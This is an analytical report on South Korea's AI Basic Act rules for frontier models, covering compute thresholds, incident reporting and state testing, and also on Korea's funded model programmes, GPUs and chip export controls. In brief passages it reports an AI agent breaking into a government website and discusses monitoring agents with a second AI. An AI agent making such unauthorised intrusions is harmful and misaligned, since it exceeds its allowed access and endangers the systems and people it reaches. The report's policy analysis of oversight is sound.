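The duties on high-impact AI depend on what people use a system for. The developer of a very large model often cannot know how it will be used, because other companies may build it into hundreds of products. Article 32 of the AI Basic Act therefore applies to the most powerful models whatever their use. The businesses responsible must find, assess and reduce a model's risks throughout its life, set up a system for monitoring and handling incidents, and submit the results to the science minister.

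### Three conditions, all required

The enforcement decree restricts Article 32 to AI that meets three conditions at once, which 김 still described as the law in November 2026:

- The total computation used in training is at least 10^26 operations.
- The AI uses the most advanced technology.
- It could have a wide and serious effect on people's lives, physical safety or fundamental rights.

Only the first condition, the compute threshold, can be checked with arithmetic. The other two are easy to forget, even for specialists. BSA's *Recommendations on Draft Notice to Implement Article 32 of AI Basic Act* (2026) lists all three conditions on one page but on the next treats any AI above the compute threshold as covered.

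The threshold is the total computation used in training, as the law firm Cooley (2026) correctly states. It is often misread as a rate per second, which would mean that no system is covered. Eichen makes this mistake, and Asia Business Daily's *Generative and High-Impact AI Must Be Clearly Labeled as 'AI'* gives both versions in one sentence.

MSIT took the EU's and California's thresholds into account when it drafted the decree in November 2025, and said it might adjust the figure as technology and risks change. The three laws use their numbers differently:

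| | South Korea | European Union | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 10^26 | 10^25 | 10^26 |
| Effect of passing it | Meets one of three conditions | The law presumes systemic risk, and the developer can argue otherwise | The developer has frontier duties, with more of them above 500 million dollars in annual revenue |
| Models below it | Outside Article 32 | The European Commission can still designate them | Outside the frontier duties |

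South Korea's safety duties for frontier AI followed those of the EU and California, although Jie (2026) reported in *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* that Korean officials described them as a world first. The EU's duties for models with systemic risk had applied since August 2025, and California's law took effect three weeks before Korea's.

### How to count to 10^26

A September 2025 draft guideline would let developers calculate training compute from hardware logs, or estimate it from theory or from empirical or statistical data, according to Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations*.

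The theoretical method needs only the design of the model and the amount of training data. Developers measure text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, a language model performs roughly two operations per parameter (one multiplication and one addition) to make its prediction, and about four more to correct itself afterwards. This gives a common rule of thumb:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

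A model that uses a trillion parameters for every token would reach 10^26 after about 17 trillion tokens. Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, and for these the formula should count only the active ones.

An empirical estimate starts from measurements. For example, a developer might record the operations in a short stretch of training and scale the result up to the whole run.

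The hardware method multiplies the number of chips by their top speed, the share of that speed they reach, and the length of the run. Suppose a company trains a model on 100,000 GPUs, each capable of 10^15 operations per second. The chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for one another, so they run at only 35 percent of their top speed. Together they perform 3.5 × 10^19 operations per second and reach 10^26 operations after about 2.86 million seconds, or 33 days. They would pass the EU's threshold in just over three days.

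The result is sensitive to the utilisation figure. If the same run lasts 35 days, it uses about 1.06 × 10^26 operations at 35 percent utilisation and just under 10^26 at 33 percent. The number format also matters, since a typical AI chip performs about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones. A developer close to the threshold could therefore choose assumptions that put its total on the side it prefers. MSIT should at least ask developers to submit their logs with the total and to check it using a second method.

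### What the count can miss

After training a model on text, developers now use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks and software rewards the successful attempts. BSA quotes a draft notice of August 2026 that counts "any training-related computation, including data pre-processing and fine-tuning" towards the total. Reinforcement learning should count under that wording. But the draft also lets developers leave out computation that made no substantial contribution to the AI's capabilities, and it doesn't define "substantial". Much of the computation in reinforcement learning goes into generating attempts, most of which may fail, and a developer could try to exclude the computation used for failed attempts.

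Distillation is harder to capture with a computation threshold. A small model trained on the answers of a large one can gain much of the large one's ability with a fraction of the computation. If the large model took 3 × 10^26 operations to train and the small one 5 × 10^24, the small one is at a twentieth of the Korean threshold. Its total would rise somewhat if generating the answers counted as data pre-processing, but nothing in the draft clearly adds the computation used to train the large model.

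Computing used to run a model does not count. Yet a model can solve harder problems if its operator lets it reason for hours or runs many copies in parallel, even long after the developer has finished counting.

### The argument over compute thresholds

ITIF argues that the compute threshold, like the labeling rules and the high-impact class, adds paperwork without accountability. Gaps in how compute is counted strengthen that argument. If a distilled model can do nearly everything its parent can, a law that covers only the parent sets its threshold in the wrong place. Better training methods make the problem worse, because each year developers need fewer operations to reach a given level of ability.

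Defenders of the compute threshold reply that nobody has a better first filter. A developer can forecast its training compute before it starts, but it can learn what a model can do only by testing it. Developers are also unlikely to cross the threshold by accident. At two dollars per GPU-hour, the 33-day run above would cost about 160 million dollars, so start-ups can tell whether they are covered without legal advice. And the threshold need not measure danger accurately if it only selects models for closer review.

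This is a good defence of the EU's threshold but a weaker one of Korea's. In the EU, a developer above the threshold can argue that its model is not dangerous, and the Commission can apply the rules to a dangerous model below it. In Korea, the two conditions about technology and impact can only exclude models. A model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations stays outside Article 32 even if a test shows that it can shut down a power grid. The threshold is defensible as a filter, but Korea also made it a necessary condition, so the law cannot cover dangerous models below it.

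### Finding, assessing and reducing risks

Most of the detail on what developers must do is in MSIT's safety guideline, which is not binding. Eichen's account of it starts with a risk management programme covering the model's whole life. Under the guideline, a developer identifies risks, including errors, bias, security holes and misuse, from research, past incidents and red-teaming, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. The developer documents its work and updates it every quarter.

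If red-teamers find that a model can write working code to break into a power company's network, for example, the developer then assesses the risk. It considers, among other things, how severe the damage would be, how likely and frequent such attacks are, and how well it could manage them. The assessors should come from several disciplines and be independent of the development, business and marketing teams. This independence is sensible because those teams have a launch date to meet, though the assessors all still work for the same company.

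The developer then reduces the risk, for example by training the model to refuse such requests or by offering its full abilities only to vetted security firms. The more serious the risk, the more senior the person who must approve the plan. Afterwards, the developer repeats the assessment to see whether the measures worked.

A company must file documents on its safety measures with MSIT within three months of determining that its model meets the conditions. If it changes the model in a way that raises the risk, or discovers a new risk, it must file again within one month. The draft notice of September 2025 also provided for annual reports, according to Baker Botts.

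These duties fall on the company that trained the model. Another company can take them on by substantially modifying the model. The guideline's examples of substantial modification include retraining a third or more of the parameters, fine-tuning that changes the risks, and building the model into a high-impact system. Under the August draft notice, a company whose substantial modifications bring a model under Article 32 takes on all of these duties.

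BSA objects that a company adapting another developer's model cannot examine the original training. For example, a Korean firm might download a model trained with 9.6 × 10^25 operations and use another 5 × 10^24 to adapt it, bringing the total to 1.01 × 10^26. If the model also meets the other two conditions, the firm must account for the risks of all the training, though it did only 5 percent of it, while the original developer has no duties under Article 32. The firm may not know the original total, since many developers do not publish one.

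BSA would limit the firm's duties to the risks its own changes create. That is fair when it comes to explaining how the model was trained, but it would leave nobody responsible for the rest of the model. Testing what a model can do does not require access to its training data, so the firm could reasonably be required to test the whole finished model without having to explain decisions it did not make.

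### Reporting an incident

Accounts of the reporting deadline conflict because they describe different texts. The draft notice of September 2025 gave companies seven days to report a serious incident, according to Baker Botts. Under MSIT's guideline, as Eichen describes it, companies should submit a first report within 24 hours, a report on the initial response within seven days and a report on the resolution within 15. The draft notice of August 2026 has the same three stages.

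The later timetable is therefore the current one, but it is not yet binding. MSIT does not appear to have issued a final notice by early December 2026. The Act already requires companies to have a system for responding to incidents. Article 32(3) leaves the methods of compliance to a ministerial notice, so the deadlines in the notice will bind companies once MSIT issues it. A company that ignored them would first face a corrective order, and then a fine only if it disobeyed that order.

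Under the draft, the reporting deadlines run from when a developer becomes aware of an incident. A developer that learns of one at 9 a.m. on 1 March must report it by 9 a.m. on 2 March, follow up by 9 March and, by about 17 March, explain the cause, the scale of the harm and its plan to prevent a repeat.

BSA objects that the draft does not specify whether the reporting period starts when a company suspects a problem or when it confirms one, which is often days later. BSA also says the draft does not settle whether the developer or the company running the service must report, and that fifteen days is too short to establish the cause of a complicated failure. It wants the period to start at confirmation and the final report to have no fixed deadline.

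BSA is right about the final report. Starting the clock at confirmation is a worse idea, since a company could delay its first report by investigating slowly. A first report needs only a few facts and could be due once the company has good reason to believe something serious has happened. California requires reports within 15 days and reserves the 24-hour deadline for imminent danger of death or serious injury. Korea could do the same. New York's law, due to apply next year, allows 72 hours. BSA also cites the EU's deadlines of two to 15 days, but those are for high-risk systems, and the EU has separate reporting rules for its largest models.

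Defining an incident is the harder problem. The draft covers AI malfunctions and comparable failures that actually infringe someone's life, body or fundamental rights, or gravely damage public safety. BSA fears that this covers trivial errors, because the constitution's fundamental rights include privacy, property and the freedom to choose an occupation.

The reporting rule may also leave out serious events. In September 2026 the Australian government announced that OpenAI had notified it of an AI agent breaking into a government website, according to 김. If the same happened to a Korean ministry, OpenAI would have to decide whether anyone's rights had been harmed and, if not, whether the harm to public safety was serious. A break-in that changed nothing might not be reportable, though the government would certainly want to know about it. An attack by a criminal using an unmodified model might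 not count either, since the model would not have malfunctioned. A list of specific events would help with both problems, as long as it includes unauthorised access and loss of control as well as the deaths, injuries and property damage that BSA proposes.

### Which models the law covers

According to Jie, when the Act took effect in January 2026, the government believed that no existing model, Korean or foreign, met all three conditions. The compute threshold alone can hardly explain this, because Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing in AI, had estimated in 2025 that xAI used several times 10^26 operations to train Grok 4. Either the government did not accept such estimates, or it thought that the models above the threshold failed one of the other two conditions.

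The ministry does not appear to have updated this assessment or published a list of covered models. It has not announced that any company has filed a safety report under Article 32.

The January position has become difficult to defend. OpenAI presented GPT-6 Astra in September as the start of the age of artificial general intelligence, according to 정 (2026), in *[이슈플러스] AGI 향해 질주하는 AI…속도조절론 속 한국 해법은 '안전한 가속'*. A company that says this cannot easily deny that its model uses the most advanced technology. It is also hard to argue that such systems could not affect the public widely and seriously now that an agent has broken into a government's website. The compute total is still an open question because leading developers usually do not disclose it.

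In practice, each developer decides for itself whether it is covered. The three months for filing run from that decision, so a company that never makes one has no clear deadline. MSIT can demand documents, but it has promised to investigate only in extreme cases during the grace period. It could settle the question without a fine or an investigation by asking the handful of companies concerned for their compute totals and publishing which models it considers covered. If it still finds none, it would have to explain what would make a model qualify.

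### What the AI Safety Institute tests

The state tests models, mostly outside Article 32. Kim Myung-joo, the director of the AI Safety Institute, told ZDNet Korea in November 2026 that the institute had evaluated the models in the government's programme for Korean foundation models. It had also taken part in assessments of AI that Kakao and the National Assembly were about to use, and had worked with a research institute in Singapore on testing agents. He gave no scores or findings, so outsiders cannot judge from his account how well the models did or how demanding the tests were.

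He was more specific about method, saying that the same model can do better or worse on a safety test in Korean than in English, so a good result abroad is not enough to predict how it will behave in Korea. Evaluators also learn little about an agent from a fixed set of questions. They have to put it in a simulated environment, give it tools and watch how it gets from its instructions to a finished task. For hacking, they have to go beyond separate security puzzles and check whether the AI can find a weakness, get into a system and reach a target on its own. Such tests are expensive because they take longer and have to be repeated.

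The institute's main problem is getting access to models. Kim said companies do not grant access just because the institute wants to test their models, and he wants to secure it before release through diplomacy and changes to the rules. The institute has so far examined models from a state programme, a Korean company and the parliament, all of which had reasons to cooperate. OpenAI and Anthropic have fewer reasons to do so, and they are not entirely free to choose. Electronic Times reported that OpenAI agreed in June 2026 to a US government request to offer its next model first to government-approved customers. A Korean institute that wants to test an American model before release may therefore need the US government's consent as well as the developer's.

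Even with access, the institute could not approve or stop a release. Kim sees its role as giving companies and the government evidence for their decisions. He has asked the government for an isolated test facility that Korean companies can share, where an AI that misbehaves during a test cannot reach other systems. He also wants other countries to accept Korean test results, so that companies don't have to repeat similar tests in each one.

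The institute plans to open a website in early 2027 where the public can report harm from AI, and 80 volunteers began reporting errors and risks in November. Kim wants companies to keep logs of what an agent was told and what it did. Kim also wants a procedure for obtaining those logs when an incident abroad affects Korean users. Without the logs, investigators cannot tell a bad instruction from a bad decision by the AI.

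MSIT plans to spend more than 6 trillion won on AI performance and infrastructure in 2027 and less than 30 billion on AI safety and trust, a ratio of about 224 to one, according to figures that the Democratic Party legislator Lee Ju-hee obtained from the ministry (박 (2026), in *AI 침해·해킹 지속되는데…안전 예산, 성능·인프라와 224배 격차*). The comparison is a little unfair, since GPUs cost far more than researchers and testing models doesn't take trillions of won. But safety spending is under a third of one percent of the ministry's whole budget. 박 also reports that the science minister had called in September for brakes that work, but the ministry plans to spend little on them.

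### The bills on high-risk models and agents

Two of the bills that legislators filed in the summer of 2026 would cover dangerous AI that Article 32 misses. On 3 August, Kim Sung-won of the People Power Party and nine other legislators proposed that the state designate and manage models that could seriously endanger national security or public safety. In the bill, the sponsors argue that high-performance models have made new threats real, and that the Act has only general rules on high-impact AI and no adequate system for managing high-risk models or responding to cyber threats.

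That account leaves out Article 32, which on paper is a safety regime for powerful models. In practice the sponsors have a point, because the article covers no model and so protects nobody. Designation would also let Korea regulate a model below the threshold, as the EU already can. The obvious candidate is a small model trained specifically for hacking.

To designate a model fairly, the government has to know what the model can do, but the institute that could assess this has no right to test it. Officials would instead have to rely on press reports or the developer's own publications, which would put the companies that publish most at a disadvantage. The bill would work better if it gave the institute access to models under consideration and required the government to publish its reasons. Designation would also have limited effect on models that anyone can download, because the government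 can impose duties on the developer but cannot recall copies already downloaded.

The other bill, which Kim Hyun of the Democratic Party and colleagues filed on 25 June, would require businesses to define in advance what an AI agent may do and to manage the risks of connecting it to outside systems. For a travel agent of this kind, the business might allow it to search flights and spend up to 500,000 won, but not to read the user's other emails. The duty would apply to agents built on models of any size. This is a sensible complement to Article 32, because much of an agent's danger comes from the accounts and tools a business connects it to.

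When businesses set the limits in advance, a company that wants a convenient product will set loose ones. Like the National Assembly researcher Jeong Jun-hwa, Kim Myung-joo would have a person approve some actions in advance. Kim would choose those that are hard to undo, such as deleting important files or spending money. He also thinks a second AI will have to monitor agents at work, since people cannot follow every step. Human approval would be easy to add to the bill, but AI monitoring needs more testing because the monitoring AI can miss things too.

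Both bills predate the events that would now be the best arguments for them. The Australian break-in became public in September. On 12 September, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, urged AI companies to slow the development of powerful systems, and 정 reports that the heads of other leading developers joined his call. Neither bill had become law by mid-November.

### The superintelligence task force

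Superintelligence usually means AI that far exceeds the best human experts in almost every field. On 6 November 2026 the National AI Strategy Committee decided to set up a superintelligence task force directly under its vice-chair, Ha Jung-woo. According to 김, the task force has until June 2027 to find ten tasks that would prepare the national AI action plan for such systems. A separate task force on cyber resilience is to produce an AI security check and at least three scenarios for complex failures at AI data centres by March.

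The action plan has room for additions. Its summary lists 12 strategic fields, from computing infrastructure and talent to culture and defence, and none has safety in its name. If the task force delivers on time, ministries will have about a year and a half to carry out its ideas before the plan ends in 2028.

The committee set the number of tasks before anyone had identified them, so the task force could easily meet its target with ten modest projects. It would be more useful to answer a few questions that Article 32 leaves open: who may test a foreign model before Koreans use it, who can order a company to withdraw one, and what the government does if the company refuses. The answers would still have to go to MSIT and the National Assembly, which may finish revising the Act before the task force reports.

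## Chips, computing power and state-funded models

MSIT enforces the safety duties for frontier models and also pays Korean companies to build large models. On 2 December 2026 the National Assembly passed a 2027 budget with 9.4 trillion won for AI at the ministry, about 85 percent more than in 2026. *AI에 9.4조원 쏟는 정부…업계 "국산 AI 구매·활용도 중요"* (김, 2026) reports that 4.6 trillion won of this is for GPUs, data and skilled staff to develop a Korean model that ranks among the world's best. If the plan works, Article 32 may cover a Korean model for the first time, and the state may own part of the company that made it.

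### From five teams to three

The older state programme for Korean foundation models began in June 2025 (Nam, 2026, *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint*). It aims for at least 95 percent of the performance of the world's leading models. MSIT started with five teams, led by Naver Cloud, LG AI Research, SK Telecom, the start-up Upstage and NC AI, a company from the games industry. The state supplies the teams with GPUs and data, tests them in rounds and drops some each time.

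In January 2026 the ministry eliminated NC AI, which had scored lowest, and Naver Cloud, whose model it found was not independent enough. Naver Cloud had used a ready-made component for processing images, with weights (the numbers a model learns in training) from the Chinese company Alibaba. The ministry then changed its original rules to admit a replacement, and Motif Technologies, a start-up, joined in February.

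The four remaining teams submitted new models for the second round in August. 서 (2026), in *독파모 2차 세부 평가 공개…SKT·LG 각각 2개 분야 1위*, gives the points for each test:

| Test | Maximum | Average | Best team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an international benchmark | 25 | 9.48 | Motif, 11.9 |
| Benchmark of the National Information Society Agency | 15 | 13.05 | SK Telecom, 13.4 |
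| Ten outside experts | 35 | 28.75 | LG, 29.5 |
| 49 heads of AI start-ups | 15 | 10.53 | SK Telecom, 11.6 |
| 185 members of the public | 10 | 7.03 | LG, 7.6 |

Motif was eliminated despite having the best result on the international benchmark, while Upstage stayed in without coming first in anything. Vice minister Ryu Je-myung explained that Motif had done less well on usability and practical application (Lee, 2026, *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut*).

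Lee (2026) reports in *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination* that Motif objected to the ministry's scoring, which shrank its 16-point lead over LG on the index to about four points. The index runs to 100, and the ministry divided every score by about four to fit the 25 points it gave the index. No model comes near 100, so most of those 25 points were out of reach for everyone. If the ministry had given full marks for the best score among the four teams, the same lead would have been worth 8.5 points. The ministry did not publish each team's total, so outsiders cannot tell whether that would have saved Motif.

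In its defence, the ministry says it wanted models people would use and had agreed the criteria with the companies beforehand. That is a fair reason to test usability, but a weaker one for letting very small differences decide the result, since the best and worst teams were only 2.4 points apart in the experts' scores and five points apart in the users' scores. Some people also suspected teams of tuning their models to the benchmark. The ministry asked Artificial Analysis, the company that runs the benchmark, which found no proof of systematic memorisation, according to 안 (2026), in *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억…정부 "모델 고도화 뒷받침"*.

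Safety played a small part in the evaluation. It was one of seven fields in the agency's benchmark, alongside mathematics, Korean and others, so it was worth about two points in 100 if the fields counted equally. The experts may also have considered it, and the ministry praised LG's model for reliability and risk management. But MSIT could require much more on safety here than it can under the AI Basic Act. A company that wants a thousand state-funded GPUs would accept a demanding safety test as a condition, and the ministry could impose one without amending the Act.

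### How far behind

The index is the best independent measure of how these models compare. Motif 3 scored 47, Upstage's Solar Open2 37, SK Telecom's A.X K2 35 and LG's K-EXAONE 2.0 31. The ministry said Motif's model ranked tenth in the world and first among models from outside the United States and China.

Motif would have reached 95 percent of the leader's score only if the best model in the world had scored below 50. The three teams still in the programme were further from that target, with 79, 74 and 66 percent of Motif's score, and Motif itself ranked only tenth. These percentages are rough because index points do not measure ability in equal steps, but the three teams' models were clearly well short of the target in August.

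Ryu said that the gap to the top had narrowed since the first round. That may be true, but the programme compares its models with the best ones of the previous six months, so a team has to improve faster than the leaders to get closer to them.

The third round runs until the end of January 2027. In mid-February the ministry will choose two finalists and support them through the end of 2027, according to 이 (2026), in *정부, 4.7조 '프론티어 AI' 12월 공모…내년 2월 출자 대상 뽑는다*. Naver Cloud regained state backing in September, when its consortium won a government project to build a cybersecurity model, according to The Korea Herald's *Naver Cloud selected for govt.-backed cybersecurity AI model project* (2026).

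### The frontier project

In the autumn the government added a second, much larger project. It plans to buy about 4.7 trillion won of equity in one or more developers, who must raise a similar amount privately. The September budget bill set aside 3.85 trillion won for 10,000 GPUs of Nvidia's new Vera Rubin class and 800 billion won for about a trillion tokens of high-quality training data, according to 서 (2026), in *과기정통부 내년 AI에 9.4조 투입…'베라루빈' 1만장 확보에 3.85조*. A further 25 billion won to train researchers brings the total to 4.675 trillion won, which is probably why some reports give the figure as 4.6 trillion and others as 4.7 trillion.

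Ryu gave the reasons in an interview reproduced in *류제명 2차관 "독파모 계속될 것⋯프론티어AI도 새롭게 추진"* (안, 2026). Companies and experts had told the ministry that spreading resources over several teams would not close the gap, and a thousand GPUs per team were too few. He called it unrealistic to aim for parity with the richest American companies, but he thought a model close to China's best open ones was achievable and would solve a great many problems.

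This goal is sensible and more modest than the slogan of a top-three AI power suggests, but it leaves the older programme without a clear purpose. Lee Seong-yeob of Korea University expects companies and public bodies to prefer the frontier model once it exists, and he doubts that both projects are needed. Choi Kyoung-jin of Gachon University points out that the older programme was also meant to produce a frontier model, and wants the government to say what the new one should achieve and by when. Both spoke to Lee (2026) for *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project*. The ministry responds that the older models will serve industry and the public sector, while the frontier model is for hard scientific problems and defence against cyberattacks.

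The timetable makes things worse for the teams. The ministry planned to invite applications for the frontier project in December, as soon as the budget passed, but it will not know the older programme's two finalists until February. It has not decided how much credit to give the finalists, whether to set up a joint company, or whether to allow foreign investment.

The new project could also make the rules on frontier models apply in practice. Each of Nvidia's B200 chips performs a little over 2 × 10^15 operations per second at top speed. If a team in the third round uses its 1,000 B200s on one model for the full six months, at 35 percent of that speed, the total is about 1.2 × 10^25 operations. That is above the EU's threshold but about an eighth of Korea's.

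On the cautious assumption that each Vera Rubin chip does only twice the work of a B200, 10,000 of them at the same 35 percent utilization would reach Korea's threshold of 10^26 operations in about 73 days. A developer could therefore cross it within the project's first year.

A model that crosses the computing-power threshold must also meet two other conditions before Article 32 applies. A developer aiming to match Chinese open models could argue that its technology is not the most advanced. MSIT would then have to rule on that argument about a model it had funded and publicly presented as world-class. If the state's investment fund holds shares in the developer, a finding that the model is unsafe would also cost the state money. The AI Safety Institute belongs to the same ministry, so an outside reviewer would be worth having before the first such case arises.

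### GPUs promised and GPUs delivered

Figures for Korea's GPUs vary by a factor of five, depending on whether they include those of private companies. In October 2025 Nvidia announced that it would supply more than 260,000 to Korea, with about 50,000 each for the government, Samsung, SK and Hyundai, and 60,000 for Naver. Slides from July 2026 by 김, a professor at Korea University, show MSIT listing "260,000 GPUs by 2030" among the government's achievements. Four-fifths of them would belong to private companies, and most had yet to arrive.

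The state's own target is at least 50,000. The action plan that the National AI Strategy Committee and MSIT published in February 2026 gives the target date as 2030 in its explanatory text but as the end of 2028 in its instruction to MSIT.

The government funds GPU purchases through yearly programmes. In 2025 it spent about 1.46 trillion won on some 13,000 GPUs, which Korean cloud companies bought and now run. The 2026 programme was worth 2 trillion won and was the first open to foreign companies, according to 최 (2026), in *'블랙웰' 넘어 '베라루빈'까지... 정부, 2조원 규모 GPU 인프라 강화사업 공고*. The 10,000 Vera Rubin chips follow in 2027.

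The 2025 purchase worked out at about 112 million won per GPU and the 2027 one at 385 million, presumably including servers and networking. The 2 trillion won for 2026 would buy about 18,000 GPUs at the 2025 price or about 5,000 at the 2027 price. The three programmes together should therefore provide between 28,000 and 41,000. The National AI Computing Center is supposed to supply the rest of the 50,000 GPUs the state is aiming to have by 2028.

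It is harder to establish how much computing power has reached users. The clearest figures are for the model programme, in which each team had about 768 GPUs in the first half of 2026 and about 1,000 in the second. Renting 1,000 for six months would cost about 40 billion won. The government has also reserved 250 billion won for a public AI service built on Korean models, which consortia led by Kakao, SK Telecom and KT will run. Part of the money is for renting about 2,000 B200 chips, which officials think can serve ten million users a day.

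The action plan required MSIT to survey the country's GPUs by mid-2026 and write a plan for distributing the state's share by the end of the year. In December Ko Byoung-chul, a computer scientist at Keimyung University, was still asking the government to publish its criteria soon and reserve some GPUs for small companies and university laboratories. His request is reasonable, because the frontier project alone will take 10,000 GPUs and the criteria will determine who gets the rest.

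### The computing centre and the data-centre act

The National AI Computing Center was planned as a joint company of the state and private investors. Its first two tenders, in 2025, attracted no bidders. Companies disliked that the public side would hold 51 percent, that private investors might have to buy out its shares later, and that the operator had to use Korean chips for up to half the centre by 2030. The government cut its stake to below 30 percent and dropped the other two conditions. In October 2025 a consortium led by Samsung SDS, Samsung's IT services company, made the only bid. It proposed a site in Haenam, on the south-west coast, with 15,000 advanced chips by 2028.

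The state gave up both its control of the centre and a guaranteed market for Korean chips to get a single bid, which suggests there are limits to what it can ask of the industry.

The special act on AI data centres, which the Assembly passed in May 2026, also favours Haenam because it exempts some centres outside the capital region from the power-grid assessment. Since 2024 anyone building a facility that draws 10 megawatts or more has needed this assessment. A Vera Rubin chip needs roughly 3 kilowatts, including its share of the server, so the frontier project's 10,000 chips would need about 30 megawatts before cooling, three times the threshold. The exemption steers construction away from Seoul, where the grid is crowded, but rural grids can be weak too, and the state used the assessment to check for this.

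Data centres are also the clearest case of industrial policy shaping AI legislation. According to 김, the framework of 6 November allows for a separate act on them to support industrial competitiveness, but it promises quick safety legislation only once misuse has become a real danger.

### Korean models on Korean chips

Most of the Korean chips that the computing centre no longer has to buy are neural processing units (NPUs). The strategy committee's target is ten verified pairings of these chips with Korean AI models.

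A pairing of model and NPU needs verifying because a model does not automatically run on every chip. Developers write most models with Nvidia's software, so an NPU maker has to translate every operation in the model into instructions for its own hardware. The maker usually also stores the model's numbers less precisely to save memory, which can make the answers worse. Testers have to compare the model's accuracy, speed, power use and cost on the NPU with those on a GPU, and check that it keeps working when many people use it at once.

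How hard it will be to reach ten pairings of models and chips depends on the rules for counting them. Three teams remain in the model programme, and Rebellions and FuriosaAI are the best-known chip designers, which makes six pairings if each team supplies one model. To reach ten, the task force will need smaller models, models for particular industries or chips from other designers. If it counts several sizes of one model separately, it could reach ten without learning much. Upstage already works with FuriosaAI, so at least one pairing should be easy.

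The second half of the target, three services running at five or more sites, is a better test because users will notice if the services are slow. MSIT also has to produce a plan by the end of 2026 for buying Korean AI chips, then buy them in stages until 2030. State purchases are the obvious way to overcome customers' reluctance to be the first to buy an NPU.

None of this replaces Nvidia for training. In another step towards independence, MSIT signed an agreement in July 2026 with AMD, Nvidia's American rival. A joint committee now meets regularly (박, 2026, *과기정통부, AMD와 AI 반도체 협력 본격화…운영위 정기 개최*). A second supplier would improve Korea's prices and delivery times, but the US government would still decide whether the chips could be exported.

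### How an American rule binds a Korean factory

Korea's strength is in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory in AI chips. Market researchers estimated that two Korean companies shipped close to four-fifths of HBM in the second quarter of 2025, with SK hynix at about 62 percent and Samsung at 17. Micron, an American company, had 21 percent. Samsung has since regained market share, so the split has probably changed.

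South Korean chipmakers cannot sell high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to whomever they like. The limits could affect, for example, a Chinese AI chip designer that wants to buy HBM3, a generation SK hynix began making in 2022, from the company's plant in Icheon, south-east of Seoul.

1. American export law covers some goods that never touch the United States. Under its "foreign direct product" rules, a product made abroad can fall under American control if the maker used certain American technology, software or equipment.
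2. SK hynix uses American machines to deposit and etch the layers of its chips. So does every other maker of advanced memory.
3. On 2 December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the export control office of the US Department of Commerce, put HBM on its list. The control covers memory that moves more than 2 gigabytes per second for each square millimetre of its area. An HBM3 stack moves about 819 gigabytes per second and covers about 110 square millimetres, which gives more than 7.
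4. SK hynix therefore needs an American licence to sell the stack to a buyer in China, or to a company elsewhere whose headquarters are in China. The bureau normally refuses.
5. If SK hynix sold it anyway, it would risk fines, prosecution and an order cutting it off from American machines, spare parts and software. Its plants could not run for long without them.

No Korean law or official appears at any step. The sale might be perfectly legal in Korea.

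Once the memory is inside a finished AI chip, its export depends on the rules for that chip. In January 2026 Washington began to consider exports to China of Nvidia's H200, which carries six stacks of HBM, case by case. Korean memory may thus reach a Chinese customer inside an American product even if the Korean maker could not sell it to that customer directly. The restriction on direct sales hurt Samsung most at first, because China accounted for between a fifth and a third of its HBM sales, by analysts' estimates.

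### The plants in China

Samsung makes flash memory, which stores data, in Xi'an. SK hynix makes working memory in Wuxi and flash memory in Dalian. These plants produce a large share of both companies' output, and they need a steady supply of machines and parts.

Since October 2022 suppliers have needed an American licence to send American equipment to advanced memory plants in China. The United States first gave the Korean companies a one-year exemption. In October 2023 it made them "validated end users", which let their plants receive approved equipment without separate licences and with no end date. On 29 August 2025 it announced that it would withdraw this status at the end of the year. It said it would license what the plants needed to keep running, but not equipment to expand them or upgrade their technology.

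At the end of December 2025, the press reported that Washington had approved the two companies' equipment shipments for 2026. The change from an open-ended status to a yearly approval makes investment harder, because memory makers plan production lines years ahead and cannot easily invest in one that may lose its supply of parts the following January. A plant that is not allowed to upgrade also falls behind, since memory makers bring out a new generation every year or two.

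According to reports at the time, the approval expires on 31 December 2026, and the plants need a new one for 2027. The control on HBM has no end date.

### Whether Seoul can use its position

The argument that Korea has bargaining power rests on the scarcity of HBM, which AI chips cannot work without. SK hynix said in October 2025 that it had sold its entire output for 2026, and a new memory plant takes years to build. Few countries could do as much damage to frontier AI development. If the Korean companies' deliveries fell by half, the world's supply would fall by about 40 percent, and Micron could not make up the difference soon. AI chip production would fall too, and every American developer would have to scale back its plans.

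Washington seems to take this into account. It withdrew the Korean plants' status but let them keep operating. In a joint fact sheet of November 2025, it also promised Korea chip tariffs no worse than those in any future deal with a country of comparable chip trade, almost certainly Taiwan. The same agreement included Korea's promise to invest 350 billion dollars in the United States, so memory chips were not the only reason for the concession.

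The argument against the threat is that Seoul could not carry it out. The government does not own the memory, so it would have to stop two private companies from fulfilling contracts, in an industry that earned about a quarter of the country's export income in 2025. The United States could retaliate by cutting off machine parts, maintenance and design software, which would disrupt memory plants within weeks. Micron would permanently gain customers. An embargo would also hurt Korea's own model, because the 10,000 GPUs the frontier project depends on contain HBM.

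The events of August 2025 support this view. Washington announced the withdrawal four days after President Lee met President Trump in the White House. Korea had about four-fifths of the HBM market at the time, but this made no visible difference. When Washington extended its control over foreign-made chip equipment in December 2024, it exempted Japan and the Netherlands, which had export controls of their own, but not Korea.

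A Korean memory embargo is not a credible threat, but Washington has a reason not to push the two companies too hard, since damage to them would spread to American AI companies. This helps Korea protect what it has, but is much less useful for getting something new, particularly outside trade. For example, the AI Safety Institute wants to test American models before their release. Memory supply would be a natural point to raise when asking for that access, but there is no public sign that Seoul has done so.

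### What these interests did to the rules

Industrial ambition influenced Korea's AI rules, as the 2026 action plan shows. The plan lists "AI regulatory innovation" as one of five tasks for building the industry, alongside computing power and models. As part of that task, the government is to make it lawful and safe to train AI on unmasked personal data, and the Assembly passed the AI special provision six months later. The plan goes further on copyright. Where a market for licences exists, the state should support it. Where none exists, developers may train on works unless the owners have refused, and pay afterwards. Developers of Korean models would be among the first to benefit, and the 800 billion won for training data would buy more.

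Supporters of delaying the AI Basic Act argued in 2025 that its rules would hold back Korean developers at a critical moment, and the science minister said in 2026 that a country still catching up could not risk slowing down. These statements show why officials wanted light enforcement. They don't prove why legislators wrote the duties as they did, because the Assembly had already settled them in December 2024.

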